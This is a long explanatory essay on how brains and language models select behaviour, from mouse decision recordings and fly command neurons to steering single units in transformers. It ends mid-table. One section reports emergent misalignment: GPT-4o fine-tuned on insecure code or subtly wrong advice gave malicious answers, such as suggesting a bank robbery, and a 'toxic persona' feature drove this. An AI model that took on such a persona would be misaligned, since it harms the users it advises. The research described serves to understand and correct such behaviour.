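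More neurons reflected the mouse's coming choice, about 4 per cent in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. Some of the strongest choice signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum rather than the cortex, where decision researchers have often looked. Signals related to movement and reward were even more widespread. Activity in 163 of the 201 regions indicated the speed of the wheel, and activity in nearly all of them indicated whether the mouse had just received water or noise.

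Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems supports a given behaviour. They add that they cannot tell whether the systems contribute differently to the decision.

### Where the mouse's expectation appears

In the second paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) looked for the mouse's expectation about the next grating. They used activity from roughly the half-second before each grating appeared, when the wheel was nearly still. For each region, they fitted a linear regression to predict, from this activity, the odds an ideal observer would have estimated by that point.

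Such a regression can easily succeed by accident. If a probe shifts slightly during a session, a neuron's measured firing rate may fall steadily, and if most of the early blocks happened to favour the right, the falling rate will seem to carry information about the odds. The researchers therefore generated 1,000 artificial sequences of trials that the mouse had never experienced for each session, and checked how well the same neural activity predicted those. They counted a result only if the activity predicted the real sequence better than it predicted 95 per cent of the artificial ones.

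By this standard, activity reflected the expectation in 73 of 242 regions (30.2 per cent), compared with about 12 that would have passed by chance. When the researchers added images of activity across the surface of the cortex and applied a stricter correction for chance results, 58 regions (24 per cent) remained. These included the visual thalamus and primary visual cortex, frontal areas linked to valuing outcomes, and motor areas down to the brainstem.

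The expectation seems to come from the mouse's own recent choices. The model that best fitted most mice averaged past choices, counting each one about four-fifths as much as the one after it. The neural signal likewise depended on the last five or six choices.

A mouse that expects the grating on the right might lean or look that way, but posture is unlikely to explain the whole expectation signal in its brain. The mouse's posture and movements did predict the expectation in 65 of the 171 sessions with good enough video. But when Findling and colleagues subtracted the part of the expectation that the video could predict, they could still find the rest in the neural activity. A similar check on eye position gave the same result for the early visual areas. The cameras may have missed some movements, however.

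Findling and colleagues set out two extreme possibilities. If the brain adds the expectation to the visual evidence at a late decision site, just before acting, only late areas should carry the expectation. If the brain instead works like one large network in which inferences run in every direction, even early sensory areas should carry it.

They prefer the second, partly because of a further analysis that tested whether the expectation signal in one region helped predict the signal in another a moment later. It did so more often than expected by chance, in both directions between the cortex and deeper structures, and from higher areas back to the primary visual cortex. These links also formed more closed loops of three regions than expected.

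This is good evidence that the expectation is not confined to a single decision site. It is weaker evidence against a single source, because one area could compute the expectation and send it to all the others. The timing analysis doesn't fully rule this out, because when one region sends the same signal to two others with different delays, one of those two can appear to influence the other.

### Why a signal can be everywhere without being used everywhere

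Recordings show which regions carry a choice signal, but not which of them use it. This is a particular problem in the last 100 milliseconds before a movement, when the brain may already have made the choice and be sending the result to other regions.

A widespread signal can be misleading, and the reward signal is an example. After a correct turn, activity in many regions rose and fell together about ten times a second, in step with the mouse's licking. Meshulam and colleagues suspect that the signal mostly reflects licking rather than anything more abstract about reward.

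Movement can also be mistaken for a decision. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, analysed more than 50,000 neurons from 28 mice in a different task. A high or low tone signalled whether to lick left or right, but the mouse had to wait 1.2 seconds before licking. Many mice fidgeted while they waited, in ways that revealed their choice. One swung a paw before licking left, and others moved their jaws. A program given only video of the mice could predict the coming lick better than chance in many sessions, though not all.

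A neuron that fires more before a left lick might therefore be responding to a moving paw. To separate the choice from the movement, Wang and colleagues examined trials on which the program guessed wrong, when the mouse fidgeted as if it would lick left but then licked right. Some neurons followed the fidgeting on these trials and others followed the choice. In a frontal area known to matter for directional licking, neurons that followed the choice outnumbered those that followed the fidgeting by 4.8 to 1. The ratio was 4.3 to 1 in the midbrain and only 1.2 to 1 in the medulla, a part of the hindbrain that controls movements of the face and tongue.

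So choice signals in the frontal cortex and midbrain are not just side effects of movement, though their share varies widely between areas. Even a genuine choice signal may do nothing in the area where it appears. Wang and colleagues point out that the brain is so densely connected that keeping all irrelevant signals out of an area might take more resources than letting them in.

### What happens when researchers silence an area

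In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) trained mice on a similar wheel task and found movement signals across the whole upper surface of the cortex. But silencing biased the animals' choices only when it targeted the visual cortex or the secondary motor cortex, a frontal area involved in planning movements.

*Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions* reports a more detailed search, in which mice had to locate sights and sounds. On about three-quarters of trials, a laser shone through the skull onto one of 52 sites for 1.5 seconds, starting when the stimulus did. The light activated inhibitory neurons, which silenced the cortex within about a millimetre. Light aimed just outside the brain had no effect on choices, but silencing visual, frontal and some other sensory sites did affect them. Silencing visual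 cortex impaired responses only to sights, whereas silencing frontal cortex impaired responses to both sights and sounds.

A mouse that can't see properly will choose badly on visual tasks whatever the rest of its brain does, so for those tasks the visual cortex resembles the radio's power cord. An area that affects choices based on either sense is a better candidate for where the brain weighs the evidence.

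The secondary motor cortex also seems to be partly responsible for the influence of past choices on new ones. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, researchers silenced this area in six mice as they made their choices on a random fifth of trials. Over 82 sessions and 44,243 trials, silencing made the mice less likely to repeat earlier choices and slower to respond. They could still choose and act, so the area was influencing the choice rather than making the movement possible.

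But the area that matters most changes with the task. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that when mice had to make decisions while navigating, silencing visual areas and other regions at the back of the cortex did the most harm, and silencing motor and premotor areas did much less. The area that matters most can also change from one moment to the next. *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions* (Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 54 mice that sometimes attended to the evidence and sometimes just favoured one side. Silencing tended to increase the bias when the mice were attentive, particularly at frontal sites, and to reduce it when they were already biased.

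These results fit neither equal contributions from every brain area nor a single decision centre in the cortex. They also leave a large gap, because light shone through the skull reaches only the upper cortex, while some of the strongest choice signals in the wheel task were deep in the midbrain and hindbrain. A useful next experiment would silence one candidate area before the grating appears while recording everywhere else. If the expectation vanished from the visual cortex too, that area would probably be its source; otherwise, the loops would be a better explanation.

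### The little person inside the head

The most popular candidate for an executive is the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, together with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep below it. On this account, the prefrontal cortex maintains a goal, and the basal ganglia control which goals are maintained and which actions are carried out.

The traditional objection to an executive is that it explains nothing. If people choose well because something in their frontal lobes chooses well, that something also needs an explanation, and putting another chooser inside it repeats the problem. Philosophers call such a chooser a homunculus, or little person. In *Making Working Memory Work*, O'Reilly (2003) complained of one "whose magical and unexplained powers make the frontal cortex smart".

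Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2006), in *Banishing the Homunculus*, tried to replace the little person with a network that learns to do the same job. Their example is a task in which digits and letters appear one at a time. If the last digit was a 1, the participant presses the right-hand key for an X immediately after an A. If it was a 2, they press that key for a Y immediately after a B. They press the left-hand key for everything else, including distractors such as C.

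The person has to keep the digit in mind for a long time while replacing the letter often. Those needs conflict, because a memory that new items can easily change is also one that distractions can easily erase. The model solves this with gates. In simplified form, each memory slot follows the rule

new content = g × input + (1 − g) × old content

where g is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. With one slot for the digit and another for the letter, the sequence 1, C, A, X goes like this:

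| Item | Gate that opens | Held in memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digit slot | 1 |
| C | None | 1 |
| A | Letter slot | 1 and A |
| X | None | 1 and A |

The X, together with the 1 and the A in memory, triggers a press of the right-hand key. If the digit had been a 2, the same letters would have triggered a press of the left-hand key.

In the model, the slots are small patches of prefrontal cortex whose neurons keep one another active. Hazy and colleagues estimate that a human brain may have as many as 20,000 of them. The gates are in the basal ganglia, where some neurons fire constantly and inhibit the thalamus. "Go" neurons inhibit these neurons, which frees the thalamus to excite a particular patch, and that patch then stores the current item. "NoGo" neurons keep the thalamus inhibited. The same circuit releases or holds back movements, so an animal can prepare an action without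 carrying it out.

Deciding when to open a gate is the job most likely to need a little person, so the model has to learn it. Storing the 1 helps only later, when an A and an X arrive. At first the network stores it by chance. If a reward follows, dopamine strengthens the Go connections. Over many trials, the dopamine burst shifts from the reward to the appearance of the 1, and the network learns to store the 1 as soon as it appears. If the network stores the C instead, it tends to make mistakes, and the resulting dips in dopamine strengthen the NoGo connections. The model learned the whole task by this kind of trial and error.

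The theory predicted that patients with Parkinson's disease, which reduces dopamine, would learn well from bad outcomes when off their medication and better from good outcomes when on it. Michael Frank and colleagues found both effects in 2004. This supports the claim about Go and NoGo learning, but provides less evidence about whether the same circuit controls what enters memory.

The model doesn't remove the little person completely. Most people can do the digit task, at least slowly, once someone has explained it, while the model needs many rewarded attempts. Something in a human brain must turn a spoken instruction into the right pattern of gates, and trial and error can't explain how it does this the first time. The model's designers also supplied the slots, the gates and the rewards.

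### Evidence from frontal damage

A goal held in memory can control behaviour without containing the answer. In the Stroop test, people have to name the colour of a word's ink, such as red for the word "green" printed in red. Reading the word is a stronger habit than naming the colour. Suppose reading supports "green" with a strength of 2 and the ink supports "red" with a strength of 1. If the goal of naming the ink adds 1.5 to whichever answer the colour supports, "red" wins by 2.5 to 2. Without the goal, the person tends to say "green".

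Damage to the prefrontal cortex has roughly this effect. Hazy and colleagues list several tests on which it impairs people, including the Stroop test and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In the card test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to work out the rule from feedback. When the rule changes without warning, patients with prefrontal damage tend to keep using the old one. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes patients who set out for a new destination and often ended up at a familiar one.

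These patients could sort cards and find their way to places, but they had trouble producing the right behaviour instead of a more practised one. That fits the loss of a part of the brain that chooses among behaviours. Luria's patients, whom Rumelhart and McClelland cited against a central controller, often kept much of an ability after frontal damage, as one would expect if the frontal lobes help to select abilities rather than provide them.

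Brain damage is imprecise evidence, however, because it rarely stays within one area and also cuts connections that pass through. *Searching for the Source of Executive Attention* (2009) argues that using the evidence to place a director of attention in the prefrontal cortex requires dubious assumptions. The patients show that choosing depends more on the prefrontal cortex than carrying out familiar actions does, but not that the prefrontal cortex chooses alone. In the gating model it doesn't, because the basal ganglia control what it holds.

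Treating the mouse results as evidence about people would also be risky. Koechlin (2014), in *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making*, argues that primates, and then humans, evolved prefrontal abilities that rodents lack, such as weighing up strategies they aren't currently using. The wheel task would hardly need these abilities, because the mice had practised it for many sessions and only the odds changed, not the rule. A person with frontal damage might do well at such a task.

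### Whether a trained arbiter is central control

Hazy and colleagues contrast their model with older theories that had a separate "central executive", and describe control as emerging from interactions between brain areas. A brain built like their model could still have a central executive, made of ordinary neurons and no longer mysterious. A thermostat, for example, still controls the temperature of a room after someone has explained how its metal strip bends.

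In the model, the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia receive information about what the rest of the brain is doing and use it to determine which goals persist and which responses prevail. This arrangement meets the definition of central control. Much of the control is also emergent because the network learned what to store and when, although the circuits that make this control possible are built in.

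Learning may rearrange real brains in a similar way. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of mesoscale brain network during visual discrimination learning*, followed ten brain regions while mice learned to lick for one pattern of stripes and hold back for another. On trials when the mice correctly held back, most regions were about equally connected at first. With training, some visual and frontal areas became hubs, while the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that contains the Go and NoGo neurons, became less prominent. On trials when the mice correctly licked, the striatum became a major receiver of signals. The comparison is based on three mice, and the connections are correlations in the timing of spikes, so they don't show which regions were directing the others.

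Control in the model is also limited. Hazy and colleagues think that the posterior cortex handles the vast majority of sensory and motor processing automatically, and that the prefrontal system only biases it when habit would give the wrong answer. Each of the thousands of gates in the prefrontal system opens or closes according to its own connections, and none oversees the rest. Rumelhart's description of simple elements that each do a small job could therefore be right about how the prefrontal system works internally and still be wrong about the brain as a whole.

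## Single neurons that switch behaviour in flies and language models

In the gating model, small parts of the brain release or hold back actions that other parts carry out. Experimenters can sometimes do something similar from outside. A fruit fly walks backwards when a researcher activates four particular neurons, and one language model answers English questions in Chinese when a researcher changes the activity of a single unit. These results show that an outsider can change behaviour at a particular point, but they don't show that the point is a control centre the system itself uses.

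### Command neurons

In 1964 Cornelis Wiersma and Kazuo Ikeda found nerve cells in crayfish that, when stimulated one at a time, set the small limbs under the tail beating in rhythm. Such cells became known as command neurons, and the name soon spread to almost any neuron that could set off a movement. In 1978 Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss proposed a stricter test. A researcher first records how the neuron fires when the animal performs the act naturally. Making the neuron fire in the same pattern should then produce the whole act (the neuron is sufficient), and removing the neuron should prevent the act (the neuron is necessary). Few neurons have passed this test, and fly researchers often use the term "command-like" for neurons that can set off an act but may not be necessary for it.

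Most of the candidates in flies are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. A fruit fly has about 1,300 of them. *Descending neuron population dynamics during odor-evoked and spontaneous limb-dependent behaviors* reports that they make up only about 1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the brain has to direct the whole body through relatively few cells.

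Feng, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed control of motor circuits for backward walking in Drosophila*, describe two ideas about how descending neurons control behaviour. In the first, one type of descending neuron sends a general signal, such as "walk backwards", and circuits in the nerve cord produce the leg movements. In the second, many descending neurons each have a small local effect, and these effects combine to produce the behaviour. The paper gives the four backward-walking neurons, nicknamed moonwalkers, as an example of the first.

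### How a few neurons recruit many others

In *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) found that the two ideas are compatible. They studied three groups of command-like neurons: a pair that makes flies walk forwards, a pair that makes them groom their antennae, and the four moonwalkers. They activated each group with a laser for five seconds at a time while recording other descending neurons, whose fibres pass through the neck.

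In all three cases, many of the other neurons became active too. The forward-walking pair activated the most and the moonwalkers the fewest. A wiring diagram of the fly's brain suggests that this is because they differ in how many other descending neurons they connect to directly. The forward-walking pair connects to 32, the grooming pair to 23 and the moonwalkers to 14.

Braun and colleagues tested whether the flies needed this extra activity by cutting off their heads and sealing the necks. A headless fly can survive and move for hours. The laser could still activate the cut fibres of the command-like neurons, but these could no longer activate other neurons in the brain. The moonwalkers still made headless flies walk backwards. Without the rest of the network, though, the forward-walking and grooming pairs produced only part of the behaviour they had seemed to command. The forward-walking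 pair made the flies contract their abdomens, and the grooming pair made them bring their front legs towards the neck.

The researchers then used the wiring diagram to predict the results for nine more groups. Five had many descending partners, and the behaviour they produced was disrupted in headless flies. One of these normally makes a fly turn, but without the head it only made the front legs bend. The other four had few or no partners and produced simple movements, such as curling the abdomen, whether or not the fly had a head.

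Removing the head is a crude test, because it also removes the senses in the head and every other signal from the brain. The neurons with many partners also tend to drive more complicated acts, which may need more help from the brain in general. A more precise test would silence only the recruited neurons. Braun and colleagues tried using light to silence descending neurons in the relevant part of the brain, but this made the flies groom, so the researchers couldn't use the method. The successful predictions make their account likely, but they don't show that the fly needs the particular neurons in the diagram.

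### What the fly's wiring suggests about choice

Most of the roughly 1,300 descending neurons in the fly brain connect to few others of their kind. Among them, 567 connect to two or fewer, while a few connect to more than 80. When Braun and colleagues used a computer program to sort the neurons into clusters, connections within a cluster were mostly excitatory and those between clusters mostly inhibitory. The clusters also roughly matched behaviours, such as walking, grooming and taking off.

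Four neurons in the take-off cluster inhibit 96, 86, 45 and 41 neurons in one of the walking clusters. This inhibition could stop a fly from walking when it is about to jump, without another part of the brain comparing the two options. The arrangement is the same as in the two groups of worm neurons that inhibit each other, but with more competing groups. So far this is only a plausible reading of the fly's wiring diagram, and the worm's wiring diagram turned out to be a poor guide to which neurons affect one another.

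Alexander Bates and colleagues later mapped the brain and nerve cord of a single fly together in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2025). They found that the cells driving muscles and glands get most of their sensory influence from the same part of the body. Descending neurons, and others that run up to the brain, link these local loops into groups suited to particular behaviours. Brain regions for learning and navigation are placed to supervise these groups. On this map, the fly has something like supervision, but the supervised circuits already control much of its behaviour themselves.

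### One unit that changes the language of an answer

In a transformer, a unit in one of the ordinary layers adds to the residual stream in a fixed direction set by its outgoing weights. The unit's activation determines only how far the stream moves in that direction. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, tested single units by adding a multiple of this direction to the stream while the model was running. In most of the models, this is equivalent to setting the unit's activation to a chosen value.

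Before the next layer uses the stream, it rescales the vector to a standard length. The effect of a push therefore depends on how far it turns the stream. The pushes were nearly always at right angles to the stream, in which case

alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

where g is the length of the push divided by the length of the stream. An alignment of 0 means the push has had no effect, and 1 would mean that the stream points entirely in the unit's direction. A push one-third as long as the stream gives an alignment of 0.32, and a push one and a half times as long gives 0.83.

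Liu's clearest example is a unit in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. At alignments of about 0.3 and above, the model answered all 12 English prompts in Chinese from the first token, and its answer to "What is a computer?" was fluent and correct. It switched to Chinese even when instructed to answer only in English. With a weaker push, at an alignment of 0.20, the switch typically took 96 tokens.

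Too strong a push reduced the text to meaningless repetition. Above an alignment of about 0.84, the model still produced Chinese characters, so a program that only counted them would have scored this as a success. The usable range depends on the model. In seven of the eight models Liu tested for this, text collapsed when the push was on average 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the stream. In Gemma 3, it collapsed at 0.31 times, or an alignment of 0.30, which leaves almost no room for this kind of switch.

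Pushing one unit in Llama-3.1-8B made the model multiply instead of add. Given "3+4=", it produced "3×4=12". This switch also began at an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4, but the product never appeared before the eighth token, however strong the push. For each of the two switching units, Liu also pushed ten randomly chosen units in the same layer with matched strength. None of them changed the language or the operation.

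Many behaviours may have no single unit that switches them. Liu tested 1,200 units and found none that made a model answer in JSON, a format for structured data. Another search of the same size found no unit that reversed the order in which a model sorted a list.

Neither of the two successful units can contain the skill it brings out, because a unit contributes only one number at each token, far too little to specify a fluent Chinese explanation of computers. Later parts of the model must already be able to produce the answer, and pushing the unit only selects it. The forward-walking neurons likewise depend on a larger network for the details.

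The effect of the language unit outlasted the push because the text already written was enough to keep the model answering in Chinese. When Liu stopped pushing partway through an answer, the model usually carried on in Chinese, whereas the arithmetic usually returned to addition. Liu then gave the model the opening of an answer in Chinese, with no push, and it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

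### A learned feature that changes a model's character

Training can also change a broad pattern of behaviour at once. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. They made sets of 6,000 questions and answers about areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set came in three versions, with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They trained copies of GPT-4o on these sets and tested the copies with 44 unrelated prompts. Every version with wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the correct versions didn't. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested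 robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

To compare the copies with the original, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations, so unlike Liu's switches it usually involves many units. The search went as follows:

1. They started with 2.1 million features from the middle layer of GPT-4o.
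2. They kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers.
3. They added each of these to the original model's activations and measured how far its answers became misaligned.
4. They kept the ten with the strongest effects, after limiting each push so that no more than 10 per cent of the answers were incoherent.

The most powerful of the ten features responded to speech by morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. How much its activity rose perfectly separated the aligned copies from the misaligned ones. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, although the tests didn't yet show any misalignment.

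Their explanation is that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Training can easily produce wrong answers by making a disreputable character more active, but this also produces that character's other behaviour. The results of retraining fit this account. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of the code-trained model to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But after longer retraining, the model that received health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that received secure code, so the broad change in character and the narrow habit of writing insecure code were at least partly separate.

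However, none of the retrained copies behaved exactly as if a single feature had changed. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it more inaccurate, while adding a sarcasm feature did.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four models with public weights. Training on subtly harmful answers made between 17 and 35 per cent of responses misaligned. The researchers then picked 126 features that looked relevant, and 25 of these could cause misalignment in a model without that training. The strongest, in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, more than training did in any of the models. In Qwen 2.5, the strongest feature reached only 16 per cent, less than training did.

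Picking features by their apparent meaning clearly helped. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also tested features picked at random from the 200 that had risen most. The best misalignment rates for these random features averaged 0.2 per cent or less, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for those chosen by meaning. But in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not consistently restore good behaviour.

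### When a switch is part of a controller

A tap just below the knee can make the leg kick, but people don't need such taps to walk. Researchers who stimulate a neuron therefore also need to check whether it has the same effect in ordinary use and whether the behaviour depends on it. *Descending control of motor sequences in Drosophila* (Simpson, 2023) similarly distinguishes the behaviours that descending neurons can induce from the information they carry when the fly is behaving naturally.

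A neuron that passes the classic test for command neurons may still not be a controller. The test identifies neurons that start one act, but a controller selects among several, so it also needs inputs with information relevant to the choice. In a stimulation experiment, the researcher supplies that information. For example, Liu decided when the model should answer in Chinese, and the unit only transmitted that decision.

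*Learning to crawl* (Gagliardi and Seminara, 2025) simulated a crawling animal as a row of suckers joined by springs. In one version, each sucker learned when to grip the ground using only the state of the springs beside it. In another, a central controller received the state of every spring and set every sucker. With 12 suckers and 11 springs, the central controller has 2,048 possible inputs and 4,096 possible actions. The central version crawled faster and was less affected when suckers failed, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of suckers.

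Of the examples from flies and language models, the moonwalker neurons come closest to meeting all these conditions. Salil Bidaye and colleagues identified them in 2014 and found that flies needed them to back away from an impassable barrier. In 2017 Rajyashree Sen and colleagues found that the neurons receive signals from visual cells that respond to approaching objects. So the fly uses and needs these neurons, and they receive relevant information. But a fly can also escape an approaching object by jumping, and nobody has shown that the moonwalkers compare jumping with backing away. They may be the command for backing away, while competition between clusters determines which action the fly takes.

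The case for the forward-walking pair is weaker. Researchers have found other descending neurons that make flies walk, so a fly probably doesn't need this pair every time it starts walking. Braun and colleagues compared activity during laser stimulation with activity during natural walking. Most of the recruited neurons behaved similarly in both, but the laser also strongly activated a few that stay quiet when a fly starts walking by itself. Their recordings left out the command-like neurons, so we can't tell from the comparison how active the pair is when a fly walks naturally.

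Liu's language unit passes the stimulation test but little else. On ordinary text, the unit's output barely changes the stream's direction, while the switch needed an alignment of about 0.3. The unit might be much more active when a user writes in Chinese, and measuring this would be an obvious next step. There is also no direct evidence that the unit is necessary. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, silenced 50 other units in the same model that responded strongly to the difference between English and Chinese, all in the last four layers, and the output language didn't change.

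In the same work, the team also switched the model's language by pushing the stream in layer 20 in a direction calculated from the model's weights for common English and Chinese tokens. This produced Chinese answers on 99.1 per cent of 580 prompts. If researchers can switch the language from two different places, success at either one is weak evidence that the language is normally selected there. The team concluded that attention spread over many parts of the model normally selects the language.

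The evidence for the arithmetic unit has a similar problem. The plus sign in "3+4=" already specifies the operation, and the push overrides it. To show that the unit normally selects the operation, researchers would need to show that it is active when the model reads "3×4=" and that silencing it stops the model from choosing multiplication but leaves the model able to multiply.

There is better evidence that models use the toxic persona feature. It became more active in every misaligned copy of GPT-4o without anyone artificially increasing it, and subtracting it reduced the misalignment. It also responds to prompts that ask the model to play a disreputable character, so its activity depends on some information relevant to how the model should behave. It is less clear whether such features are necessary for misalignment, because subtracting the strongest ones in two of the later models didn't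 reliably reduce it. The 62 per cent result from Gemma 3 also shows that artificially increasing a feature can have a much larger effect than the training it is supposed to explain.

If the feature is part of the model's control, it works more like serotonin in the worm than like a command, because it makes many kinds of bad answer more likely without specifying any of them. It also emerged through learning. Vetter and colleagues found that the web pages that most strongly activated such features were often about villains and domination, although they couldn't check whether the models had trained on those pages. In the misaligned copies of GPT-4o, a training program raised the feature's activity by reducing the model's loss on wrong answers, so the new character didn't arise from the model alone.

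## A shared workspace that formed inside a language model

Changing one unit or feature can alter a language model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how information gets from the parts of the model that compute it to the many parts that might use it. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude models pass much of this information through a small set of shared representations that nobody designed. They named the set the J-space and compared it to the global workspace, which some neuroscientists think does a similar job in the brain.

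### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. He pictured the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation, each doing a job such as seeing, understanding speech or controlling movement. The workspace is a small shared store that connects them. Every processor receives the information that enters it.

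Suppose someone smells smoke while reading. The information may have little effect if it stays in the processors for smell. But if it enters the workspace, speech, memory and movement can all use it, so the person can say that something is burning, remember that the oven is on and get up to check.

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned the idea of a shared workspace into a theory about neurons. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache describe the workspace as a network of large neurons with long axons, spread across the cortex but most common in the prefrontal, parietal and higher temporal areas. They expect it to have very limited capacity, which would explain why people concentrating on one thing can miss a person in a gorilla suit walking past.

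They also expect ignition, a sudden jump in activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus. A faint image produces a small wave of activity that dies away, whereas a slightly stronger one sets off activity that spreads through the cortex and sustains itself. An image exactly at the threshold produces the small wave on some trials and the sustained activity on others, but rarely anything in between.

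A workspace with limited capacity needs some way to select what enters it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) treats attention as the policy for admitting relevant information and excluding the rest. The theory therefore has two components, a workspace and a way to control access to it, and researchers could find the first without the second.

### How the Jacobian lens works

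People can put the contents of their workspace into words, so psychologists usually find out what is in it by asking. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for representations that a model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did.

They started from the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. A tiny change to the stream in a middle layer alters the final vector at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, in which each entry gives how fast one number in the final vector changes with one number in the earlier vector. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses an average of many of these tables for each layer:

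J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the stream in the chosen layer at token t, and h_final(t′) is the final vector at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 pieces of text. To read a vector h from the middle of the model, the lens multiplies it by J, rescales it and applies W, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final vectors into scores for tokens:

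scores = W × norm(J × h)

The highest-scoring tokens are those that this vector would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later.

The averaging separates what a representation stands for from how the model uses it in one context. Suppose a researcher slightly strengthens the direction for "spider" in ten texts. In each text, the score for the word "spider" rises by 1. In one text, a question about how many legs the animal has, the score for "8" also rises by 3. A lens based on that text alone would label the direction "8". Averaged over all ten texts, the score rises by 1 for "spider" and 0.3 for "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

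An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly to the middle of the model. It works well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, where the model uses the stream's dimensions differently. The J-lens approximately corrects for that difference. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the J-lens as the best local linear approximation of what the later layers do, and find that it mostly reflects a few concepts that the model is likely to express soon.

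### A small part of the activity

The J-lens gives one direction in the stream for each token in the model's vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions can produce any vector. The J-space contains only the vectors formed by adding a few of these directions in positive amounts.

The J-space is similar to a town with eight straight roads leading out of it. A traveller who can combine two of the roads' directions can reach any point on the map, but a traveller limited to one road can reach only points on the roads. In the J-space, the limit is usually about 25 directions instead of one.

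Gurnee and colleagues chose that limit because about 25 directions were typically active above chance at any point in the model. Together, these directions never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. Most of the remaining variance seems to reflect lower-level information, such as whether a number is the first digit of a page range.

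### Swapping one concept for another

In the simplest test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens, and the model answered "Soccer". They then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the stream. For example, if a vector contains 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby", the swap changes it to 0.5 of "Soccer" and 3 of "Rugby" and leaves everything else alone. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

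This is not very surprising, because the method picks directions for their effect on what the model says. A better test is whether other representations of the same concept would work equally well. To get a fuller representation of each concept, the researchers recorded the model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the part outside it.

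After the researchers rescaled both parts to the same strength, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the other part. The smaller effect disappeared when they held the relevant J-space values at their normal levels, so it had worked by changing the J-space later in processing.

The method gives less reason to expect the same directions to matter for reasoning the model never puts into words, but they did in tests. When the model was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, a swap produced the answer that matched the new word 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per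 cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the two animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the two answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer. If the "spider" direction had changed the answer directly because it contained a little of "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth. In Opus 4.5, the steps of a calculation also appeared in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 in later layers, then 49 near the end.

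A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 at double strength. It worked on 42 of 48 trials with countries and on none with numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them don't match the ones the lens finds.

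### Answers change, but the Spanish continues

The most informative experiment for the question of control used passages in Spanish that never mentioned which language they were in. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was processing the instruction that went with the passage:

| Task | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
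| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Detected | Detected |

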